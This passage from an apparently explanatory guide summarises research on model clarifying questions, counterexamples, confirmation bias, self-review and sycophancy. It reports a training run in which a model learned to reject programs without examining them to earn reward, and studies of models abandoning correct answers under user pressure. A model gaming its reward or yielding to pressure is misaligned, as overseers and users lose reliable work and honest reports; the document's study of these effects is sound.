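In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of missing or ambiguous information harm agents' performance most. They rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model's tools and manage its context, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to the constraints. Gains are in percentage points, and all other results are percentages.

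| Gap in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | +6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | +24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | +6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | +9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | +3.1 |
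| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | +3.2 |

A missing goal usually stops the work, so the user notices. When constraints were missing, the agents finished as often as usual but almost always broke a rule they hadn't been given. The user would have to deal with the consequences, though it is harsh to fault an agent for breaking an unstated rule.

The agents received no replies to their questions, so the last column is an estimate. For each run that asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness with full instructions:

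estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the run contained a question and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and F is the average success with full instructions. This assumes that the user's reply fills every gap. Even so, asking would have helped little with constraints, because the agents rarely asked about them. The harness also made a considerable difference. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the others, which is another reason to test the complete product.

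*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that as a model asks more questions, its performance on software tasks often levels off or declines and the burden on the user increases. The paper suggests that the extra questions add irrelevant or unusable information to the context. Users may also guess when they do not know the answer.

### Choosing when the model should ask

A user can have the model ask every time, ask only when something triggers a question, or answer with its assumptions stated.

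Asking questions every time makes sense for long jobs that an agent will do unattended and that would take a lot of work to redo. One round of questions before the work starts is usually enough to begin with. In the real conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, on average 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. As with a list of conditions, the questions should be few and limited to those that could change the work.

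Asking only when a trigger fires saves the user's time, but the trigger has to be reasonably accurate. Wagner's method needs access to a model's activations, so only organisations that run open-weight models themselves can use it. Other organisations can use simple rules that do not rely on the model's judgement. Software can refuse to send the model a dosing question that lacks the child's weight, or a contract question that lacks the governing law. It can also require permission before an agent deletes data, sends a message or spends money, which addresses the constraints that agents rarely ask about. These rules are an untested recommendation, and they catch only the gaps that someone anticipated.

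Stating the assumption is best for quick work that is easy to correct. The model should put the assumption in the same sentence as the figure, so that a colleague who copies the figure also copies the assumption. This approach is riskier for an agent, which may build many files on the assumption before anyone reads it. When a premise is doubtful, however, answering and adding an objection has an advantage over the instruction Wagner tested, which told the model to object instead of answering. If the objection is wrong, the user spends a moment reading it but still has the answer.

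## Requesting counterexamples and the case for the opposite answer

Listing conditions and questioning premises both examine the request, but a user can also ask the model for objections to its answer. Models readily produce objections to sound answers as well as unsound ones, so asking for them is useful only if someone can check them.

### Four requests for an objection

Suppose a wholesaler asks a model how to encourage larger orders. The model recommends taking 10% off the whole bill when the goods come to £500 or more at list price. It adds that a larger order will always bring in more money.

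The wholesaler could ask for a counterexample, a single case that contradicts a general claim, here the one containing "always". He could ask for a failure condition, a circumstance in which the discount would not achieve its purpose. He could ask for the strongest case for the opposite answer, that he should offer no discount. Or he could ask for a premortem, in which the model assumes that the discount has already failed and explains how.

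| Request | A useful reply | How to check it | An empty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Two specific orders, the larger of which brings in less | Work out both bills | "Some customers may behave differently" |
| Failure condition | "The discount loses money unless sales to these customers rise by half" | Compare the profit margin with the sales records | "It may fail if the market changes" |
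| Opposite case | "Most orders over £500 come from customers who already order that much every month" | Count them in the ledger | The original reasons turned round, with no new fact |
| Premortem | "Customers merged two small orders into one, so sales stayed flat and bills fell" | Ask whether customers could do this, then watch for it | "Communication was poor and staff did not support the plan" |

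Working out the failure condition takes one calculation. If goods listed at £100 cost the wholesaler £70, he earns £30 on them without the discount and £20 with it, so he has to sell 50% more to earn the same profit. The premortem is the hardest to check because its events are invented, but it can still give the wholesaler something to watch for, such as a fall in the number of small orders.

### From a business rule to a counterexample

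The first step is to state the claim so that a single case could contradict it. A wholesaler can restate "larger orders bring in more" as "for any two orders, the one with the higher list price has the higher bill", then ask the model, "Give me two orders covered by this rule where the one with the higher list price has the lower bill, and show both calculations."

If L is the list price, the rule sets the bill as

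bill = L, if L is below £500
bill = 0.9 × L, if L is £500 or more

An order of £490 costs the customer £490, and an order of £520 costs £468, so the larger order brings in £22 less. Since both orders fall under the rule and the arithmetic is right, the claim is false.

A reply can look like a counterexample but fail one of those checks. A customer with a separately negotiated price is outside the rule. A £520 order that the customer later returns is a matter for the returns policy. Orders of £300 and £400 fall under the rule but are consistent with the claim.

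A good counterexample also shows where to look for more. The discounted bill stays below £499.99 until the list price reaches about £555, so every order between £500 and £555 brings in less than one just under the threshold. The wholesaler could discount only the part above £500:

bill = 500 + 0.9 × (L − 500), if L is £500 or more

This bill rises with every extra pound. He should also ask for a counterexample to the new rule, since a fix can introduce a new fault. He may still decide to keep the old rule, because the counterexample refutes only the word "always" and doesn't show that the discount is a bad idea.

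Claims that depend on the meaning of an ordinary word are harder to settle. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models repeatedly looked for counterexamples to an analysis of a concept and revised the analysis to handle them. Even well-trained people can disagree about what makes a good counterexample, and more rounds produced longer analyses that were not necessarily better. A lawyer testing a definition of "reasonable notice" this way will probably have the same problems, and may gain little from additional rounds.

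### Where these requests come from

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston named the consider-the-opposite method in a 1984 paper. They showed people with firm views on capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. People in this position tend to rate the study they agree with as better and become more convinced of their view. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to prevent this. It worked much better to have them ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The method had a similar advantage in a second experiment, in which people tested an impression of someone's personality.

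Later work found that asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that people given the difficult task of listing ten ways an event might have turned out differently became more inclined to see the actual outcome as inevitable, while people who listed only two did not.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*. He cited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it. That study measured what kinds of explanation people wrote, not whether the explanations were correct. It found that treating the event as certain affected the explanations, while setting it in the past rather than the future made little difference. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people assess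 a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other forms of criticism did, such as listing its drawbacks. Lower confidence may prompt people to improve a plan, but the plan is no better until they do. None of the experiments on models below tests a premortem, so its use with models rests on analogy.

### Whether models try to prove themselves wrong

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason studied it in 1960 by telling 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule. To find the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers and learned whether each one fitted. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and then try 8, 10, 12. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so every set that matches this guess also fits the rule, and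 testing such sets cannot reveal the mistake.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of this task. Each game started with three numbers that fitted several possible rules. In one example, the numbers are 12, −36 and −36. The hidden rule is that all three are even, but the model guesses that the second and third must be equal. The model alternated between stating its current guess and proposing three numbers to test, for 45 rounds. It was told whether each test fitted the hidden rule, but not whether its guess was right. A game counted as a success if any of the guesses was correct. Another language model judged this, and it agreed with a human check 99% of the time.

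The researchers scored confirmation bias by comparing two kinds of test. A compatible test fits the model's current guess, and an incompatible one breaks it:

I:C = number of incompatible tests / number of compatible tests

A model that made 10 incompatible tests and 40 compatible ones would score 0.25. A lower score means more confirmation bias. In Wason's study, the six people whose first announced rule was correct averaged 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24.

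The score is imperfect because a test that fits a wrong guess can still disprove it if the hidden rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues say their rules are generally broad, but the test set includes some narrow ones, such as "all the numbers end with 1". If a model guessed "all odd" and tried 3, 5, 7, the result would show that the guess was wrong, but the test would still count as confirmation.

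The study tested two instructions adapted from research on people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick one feature of the example, construct three numbers that are opposite in that respect, and check whether they still fit the hidden rule. Dual-Goal tells the model that there are two kinds of triple, DAX and MED, and asks it to find the rule for each. DAX triples fit the hidden rule and MED triples are all the others, so the task is logically the same, but testing a triple that does not fit the first guess now counts as exploring the second rule. In the example game, the model tried 2, 4, 6, learned that it was DAX, and dropped the idea that two numbers had to be equal.

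The researchers ran eight models, three of them both with and without thinking, and played 80 games under each condition.

| Model | Success: no instruction | Success: Think-in-Opposites | Success: Dual-Goal | I:C: no instruction | I:C: Think-in-Opposites | I:C: Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With thinking** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
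| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| **Without thinking** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
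| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 38% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

Without special instructions, every model made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. In models with thinking on, Dual-Goal raised success by an average of 15 percentage points and Think-in-Opposites by 12, and both raised the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests. All four changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted p below 0.0001). The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, matches only the results with thinking on. Across all eleven rows of the table, success rose from 32% to 41% with Think-in-Opposites and to 37% with Dual-Goal.

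When models ran without thinking, neither instruction reliably changed the I:C ratio. Think-in-Opposites still raised success by six points, while Dual-Goal lowered it by six. Under Dual-Goal, Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33% to 10%, and all its successes came on the first guess, before it had tested anything. The required format may be partly responsible. A reply could contain only a one-line test or a guess (two lines under Dual-Goal, one for each rule), so a model with no hidden reasoning had nowhere to work out the opposite of its guess. The listing prompt may have had the same problem on CORE-100.

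It is less clear that trying to disprove a guess caused the gains. Thinking raised the success of all three Qwen models while lowering their I:C ratios, so a model can get better at this task while becoming more biased by this measure. The instructions also made most thinking models write more per turn, and the study did not include an equally long instruction unrelated to opposites. In a further check, three Qwen models chose from a list of possible rules and had only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised the I:C ratio of Qwen3-32B from 1.00 to 2.05, but its success rose only from 77% to 79%. Qwen3-14B's success did not improve, and Qwen3-8B's rose by nine percentage points.

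#### Whether the effect carries over

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried Think-in-Opposites on a puzzle that psychologists designed for children, in which the player has to work out which objects switch on a machine and how they combine. The instruction raised success by an average of nine points in models with thinking on and 0.3 points in the others. Most of the gain came from Qwen3-32B, whose success rate rose from 57% to 86%. The researchers left out Dual-Goal because a guess about objects has no obvious opposite. Many professional recommendations don't have one either.

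They then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on number-game tests that the models had produced under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, and ran them without the instruction. The larger model kept its gain on the number game, scoring 64%, and solved 77% of the object puzzles, up from 57%. The smaller model's gains on both were not significant. On hard mathematics problems, each model was told when its answer was wrong and could retry up to five times. The trained Qwen3-8B solved 60% of one set, up from 33%, and 40% of another, up from 30%. The larger model's gains of seven and two points were not significant.

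In the mathematics test, the models only had to reconsider wrong answers. A user asking for objections doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and the study does not measure how often the trained models would abandon a correct one.

Parab (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, also used the question "What if this step is wrong?" in training. Small models criticised their own solutions to school mathematics problems and learned from the results. The abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points, but the detailed results show gains of 0.2 to 2.7. A one-billion-parameter Llama model gained two to three points with one or two critiques, but less than one point with three. This is weak evidence, though it fits the finding that people do worse when asked to produce too many alternatives.

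### Breaking a wrong program

Computer programs offer a strict test of counterexamples, because running the program on the proposed input shows whether it fails. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark built from incorrect programs submitted to programming contests. The model receives a problem and a faulty program, and must produce an input that the problem allows and for which the program gives a wrong result. The best model found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs, although the researchers estimated that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Showing models a correct solution helped little.

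A model can solve a problem and still fail to refute a wrong solution to it. To solve the problem, it needs one method that works, and it can choose a familiar one. Refuting a wrong solution requires it to follow someone else's method, find where that method departs from the problem, and construct a case that triggers the fault. That case can be hard to find because some faults affect very few inputs, and a correct solution gives the right result for any input without showing which input to try. Similarly, an accountant may calculate every deduction correctly and still not think of the one unusual lease that a colleague's spreadsheet gets wrong.

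Models have improved a great deal since. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 broke 75.7% of faulty programs at the first attempt, and that the best model tested broke 81.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 9% because the programs come from different collections, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The ability still varies widely between models, and *CodeHacker* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark, also finds that it separates the stronger reasoning models from the rest.

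Part of the later test includes correct programs as well as faulty ones. Its harder set has 630 programs, a third of which are correct. Each model had to say whether a program was correct and, if not, give an input that made it fail.

| Model | Judged correctly whether the program worked | Broke the faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 64.6% | 21.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 71.0% |
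| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| Arbiter (Qwen3.6-35B after training, with tools) | 84.5% | 79.4% |

A reviewer that called every program faulty would be right about 67% of the time. The first two models did no better, and they could demonstrate a fault in well under half of the faulty programs. On another collection of 1,046 subtly faulty programs, Qwen3.6-35B called 87.6% faulty, so a user who saw only its verdicts would have thought it an excellent critic. It could demonstrate a fault in only 10.9% of the programs.

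Qwen3.6-35B found more counterexamples when it could run code. Across all the collections, it broke 16.1% of the faulty programs by reading them, 40.6% when it could write and run its own tests, and 62.7% after the training that produced Arbiter. For professional work outside programming, the nearest equivalent is to give the model a spreadsheet or the actual records, so it can test a suspected counterexample before reporting it.

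### What arguing the other side does to confidence

People also ask for the opposite case to get a more realistic estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult questions. When they had to predict a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right but were right less than 10% of the time. On easy tests they tended to be underconfident.

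*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of an opposite-case prompt. Three models wrote patches (changes to existing software) for 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model then reviewed its own patches and estimated the probability that each one worked. The ordinary prompt asked whether the patch was correct, while the adversarial prompt told the model that its job was to find problems and then asked for the estimate.

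With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches an average 73% chance of working when 35% worked, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when 22% worked. The adversarial prompt reduced this overconfidence, and the share of failing patches that reviewers gave at least a 70% chance fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance to a reasonable-looking one-line fix that failed. The adversarial reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later step would still leave out the new field.

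But when most patches fail, any instruction that lowers every estimate will bring the average estimate closer to the actual success rate. A useful objection should lower confidence more for patches that fail than for patches that work. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the drop in confidence separately, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fall in confidence, working patches | Fall in confidence, failing patches | p-value of the difference |
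|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to search for problems only lowered its estimates of success, for good and bad patches alike. A statistical correction to its ordinary estimates cut the typical gap between stated and actual success to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the adversarial prompt. The other two models seem to have become better at telling good patches from bad ones, but with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The adversarial review also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23.

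An opposing argument can also lower confidence too far. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gave models advice on a question they had already answered, then compared their new confidence with that of an ideal observer who weighed the advice correctly. Models that could see their earlier answer and received neutral advice were too confident. Models that received opposing advice gave it too much weight and became underconfident, whether or not they could see their earlier answer. Asking a model to write the opposing case itself may have a similar effect, although the study did not test that.

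Presenting the answer as someone else's may help. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in an answer to a school mathematics problem was up to 19.5% higher when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared to come from the user. A user could paste the recommendation into a new conversation as a colleague's proposal before asking for the case against it.

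### Objections to sound answers

A model asked for objections can produce them even when the answer is sound. The counterfactual check described earlier, a prompt of this kind, made DeepSeek R1 act on absent constraints in about 43% of its replies.

Deng, Li and colleagues saw the same thing during training. In one trial run, they rewarded the model only for judging correctly whether a program worked, and 85% of the training programs were faulty. The model learned to reject programs without examining them. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final version, the model earned 0.05 points for a correct rejection and a further 0.75 if it also supplied an input that broke the program.

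Users can apply the same principle by giving an objection no weight until someone has checked it. The wholesaler works out the two bills, or counts the regular customers in his ledger. An engineer told that a beam will fail under snow recalculates it with the snow load from the building code. A programmer runs the software on the suggested input. If the check doesn't support the objection, the user should drop it and leave the answer unchanged, however persuasive the objection sounds.

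A counterexample can be valid even when the explanation that comes with it is wrong. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses. When the diagnosis was correct, the accompanying input broke the program 71.6% of the time, and when it was wrong or vacuous, the input still did so 10.3% of the time. So a user who has confirmed an error should check the explanation separately. The explanation matters for the repair, since other models using Arbiter's feedback to fix their programs generally got better results when the verdict came with a diagnosis than when it came with a counterexample.

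An answer can be wrong even if a model finds no counterexample to it. The strongest model in the October test failed to find one for nearly a fifth of the programs known to be faulty. Some objections, such as a prediction about how a competitor will respond to the discount, are impossible to check in the time available. The wholesaler can record such an objection as unconfirmed, note what event would confirm it, and limit the discount to a trial period.

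## Having a model review the answer

A user who cannot check every objection personally can have a model do some of the checking. In a model review, a model reads a finished answer and reports whether it does what the user requested. There are four ways to set up such a review.

| Reviewer | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Adds an instruction to look again | The first misreading stays in the context |
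| The same model in a fresh context | Removes the conversation, so the answer no longer appears as the model's own | The model may misread the request the same way again |
| A different model | Brings different training | Models often make the same mistakes |
| A model with an external test, such as running code, recalculating or looking up a source | Adds a result that no model made up | The test may check the wrong thing |

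None of the studies below compares all four on the same answers, so the table's order is based on reasoning about causes, not on measurements.

Every reviewer needs the original request, in the user's own words, and the documents that came with it. A reviewer that is given only the accountant's depreciation schedule can check the multiplication, but it needs the lease to find out that the company does not own the vans. A summary by the first model is a poor substitute because it may repeat that model's misreading.

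The reviewer also needs the answer, but it seems safer to send it in a second message, after the reviewer has written down what a correct answer must achieve. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeating a wrong answer to a model swayed it in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave the answer. Models that abandoned a correct answer then gave the wrong one an average probability of 0.92, so a reviewer's confident agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Nobody has tested whether sending the answer second helps catch framing errors.

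### Asking the same model to look again

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models improve their answers by criticising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on using the known correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without them, every model tested was less accurate after two rounds of review than before. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the same problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the wrong options often look plausible. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

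They also found that some review prompts described the task more fully than the original prompt had. When they put the fuller description into the original prompt for a writing task, the model's first answer scored 81.8, and a review lowered the score to 75.1. The original prompt should therefore include anything a reviewer will look for.

A review can correct many errors and still lower accuracy, because it also changes some correct answers. If A is the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers the review fixes and b the share of right answers it breaks, then

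accuracy after review = A × (1 − b) + (1 − A) × f

Suppose a review fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones. The table shows what happens to 100 answers.

| Right before | Wrong before | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 12 | 6 | 66 |
| 80 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 78 |
| 90 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 84 |

The review helps only if A, the share of answers that were right beforehand, is below f / (f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers it corrects and b is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Here that threshold is 75%. A firm that started with 80 right answers out of 100 and recorded only the errors its reviewer caught would count six corrections and miss the eight right answers that the review made wrong.

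Newer models review their own work better than those of 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models answered questions, then reviewed and revised their answers without outside help. Average accuracy across the models rose on every test, but individual results varied widely. The table shows some of them as percentages of all questions. The logic puzzles ask for true or false values that satisfy a formula, and the reasoning questions are the multiple-choice part of a difficult general question set.

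| Model and test | Right before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reasoning questions | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning questions | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| Mistral Large, reasoning questions | 27.8 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 26.5 |
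| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning questions | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |

Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 both fixed a fair number of reasoning errors but scored slightly lower overall after review. Even a higher score doesn't always mean the review worked. On a set of expert-level questions, Haiku rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it kept only 2.5 of its original 11 points, which looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. In a word game, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower. Users can watch for this by counting how often a reviewer changes an answer. Stav and colleagues did not compare a review with a vote among several independent attempts, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation rather than the review itself.

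Reviews removed about two thirds of the errors on the logic puzzles, where a model can test a solution against every condition in the formula. Across the kinds of reasoning question, reviews helped more when the answer was easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). This suggests they will help less with framing errors, because the deciding condition is often missing from the text and the reviewer has nothing to test the answer against. If the user supplied a list of confirmed conditions, the reviewer could test the answer against those.

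In *MatSciBench* (2025), which tested models on materials science questions, five non-thinking models corrected 233 answers by reviewing them but spoiled 342. Of the spoiled answers, 69.6% went wrong because the model criticised a correct answer and then changed it. Of the successful corrections, 15.2% fixed a misreading of the question, the category closest to a framing error, while more than half fixed a formula or a calculation.

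### "Are you sure?"

Users often ask for a review just by expressing doubt. That gives the model no new information about the task, but it suggests that the user wants a different answer. An early experiment, *Are You Sure?* (2023), found that such challenges lowered accuracy.

When challenged, small models still abandon right answers more readily than they correct wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested several kinds of pushback on a Qwen and a Llama model. The models switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases where they had been right, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. By the formula above, this pushback would help only a model that started with fewer than about a quarter of its answers right. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise found that challenges without content turned correct answers into wrong ones,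 and that neither challenging a model nor asking the question again corrected wrong answers.

Larger models vary more in how they respond to being challenged. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, following their answers with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models gave up correct answers and others kept them, and first-attempt accuracy alone did not explain the difference.

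The wording of the challenge matters too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and measured

effect = share of answers changed with the objection − share changed without it

On 240 moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5-mini's rate of changed answers by 38.1 percentage points, while mild doubt raised it by only 4.7. Doubt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate more (21.7 points) than the opinion did (13.1), and neither changed Opus 5's rate. Across ten of the models, the ranking by response to opposing opinions had practically no relation to the ranking by response to doubt, so a product that rarely changes its answers under one may change them often under the other.

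Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so those changes are neither corrections nor mistakes. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang could tell corrections from mistakes. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A user should therefore treat an unexplained reversal as no more reliable than the first answer, and ask for the calculation or document that changed the answer.

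*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found cases in which a reasoning model's working stayed correct under repeated pressure while its stated answer changed to a wrong one. The strong evidence comes from a single model family, Qwen3, but it is a reason to read the working, where a product shows it, before accepting a changed answer.

Training models to resist all pushback would also make them resist valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's tendency to give up correct answers when the user offers nothing new can weaken its ability to correct wrong ones when the user supplies evidence. It therefore helps to include evidence when challenging an answer. "The vans are on the lease in the attached file, so does the company own them?" gives the model a fact to check its answer against, unlike "Are you sure?" Even a specific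 question may fail if the wrong answer came with a full structured argument, as Jo's few cases suggested.

### Moving the answer to a fresh context

Models are better at correcting an error when it appears to be someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest example, the text says that 1 + 1 is 3. When the user had written it, the model explained that the sum was 2. When it appeared as the model's own reply, the model simply stopped. Tsui measured the difference as

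blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On altered school mathematics solutions, a version of Llama 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 recovered from 91.6% of errors shown as its own and 88.9% of those shown as the user's. Tsui traces the difference between ordinary and reasoning models to training text. Ordinary training examples almost never show someone correcting their own mistake, while examples written by reasoning models do so constantly. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot of the ordinary models by 89.3%. However, every item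 in the test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers "Wait" would lead a model to abandon.

These planted errors also make a fresh context look more useful than it probably is. When Tsui presented models' own errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The sample prompt doesn't ask the model to check the text. A direct request might catch more, but most errors would probably remain.

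Framing errors are likely to be harder still to catch, because the reviewer rereads the request with the same training. Wunderlich ran the car-wash question ten times on each model, starting afresh each time, and most models never chose driving. A fresh context removes the influence of the earlier answer, which matters most after a long conversation, but the model may still miss a consideration it habitually overlooks.

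### Whether the reviewer should see the reasoning

A reviewer that sees only the answer will miss some faults in the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 pieces of written reasoning and found 24 that reached the correct answer despite an error. In most of them the error did not invalidate the argument for the answer, but in two the model had no valid argument and was correct by luck. Such faults matter when someone will reuse the method, as an accountant does with last year's spreadsheet.

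However, a model that sees its earlier reasoning during the review can repeat the error in it. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) compared two kinds of second attempt. In one, the model received its earlier reasoning and answer and had to improve them. In the other, it received only the answer, checked it, and then solved the problem from the beginning. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

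| Task | First attempt | Second attempt, with reasoning and answer | Second attempt, with answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python functions | 81.1 | 85.9 | 90.2 |
| Writing short programs | 56.8 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| Choosing software commands, easier set | 55.1 | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| Choosing software commands, harder set | 38.6 | 55.6 | 57.1 |

The difference nearly disappeared on the easier commands, where the reasoning was short and there was little to leave out. On mathematics problems, accuracy collapsed when the model kept receiving its accumulated reasoning over many rounds. These results are consistent with errors carrying over from old reasoning, but the instructions also differed. The model was told to refine its work in one case and to start over in the other, which may account for part of the gap.

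Huang and Zhang planted answers in the conversation, either as bare verdicts or with a rationale. When nobody objected, models were less likely to change an answer that came with a rationale. In arithmetic, a planted derivation could make models keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. On the moral questions, filler that only claimed careful thought had much of the same effect under pressure as a real argument, so a good part of the effect came from the text's length and form.

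A sensible compromise is to show the reviewer the reasoning only after it has checked the answer against the request and recorded its verdict. It then reads the reasoning to look for faults in the method.

### Using a different model

A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 two-option questions wrong. If e is that error rate and r the correlation between their errors, then

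share both get wrong = e² + r × e × (1 − e)

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64 | 4 | 32 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 14% |
| 1 (identical) | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |

If the models' errors are independent, their agreement lowers the risk of a wrong answer from 20% to 6%. If the models make identical errors, the risk stays at 20%, and no disagreement alerts the user to a mistake.

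A reviewing model can make the same error as the model it reviews. On the car-wash question, 42 of Wunderlich's 53 models chose walking on the single run, so two of them picked at random would have agreed on the wrong answer 62% of the time. That question is an extreme case, but models from several companies were also weak on presence constraints in the larger stress test. In the picture puzzles of *AhaPro* (2026), two related Qwen models were both wrong at first on 68 of 161 puzzles. When they reconsidered those 68, one corrected four and the other ten.

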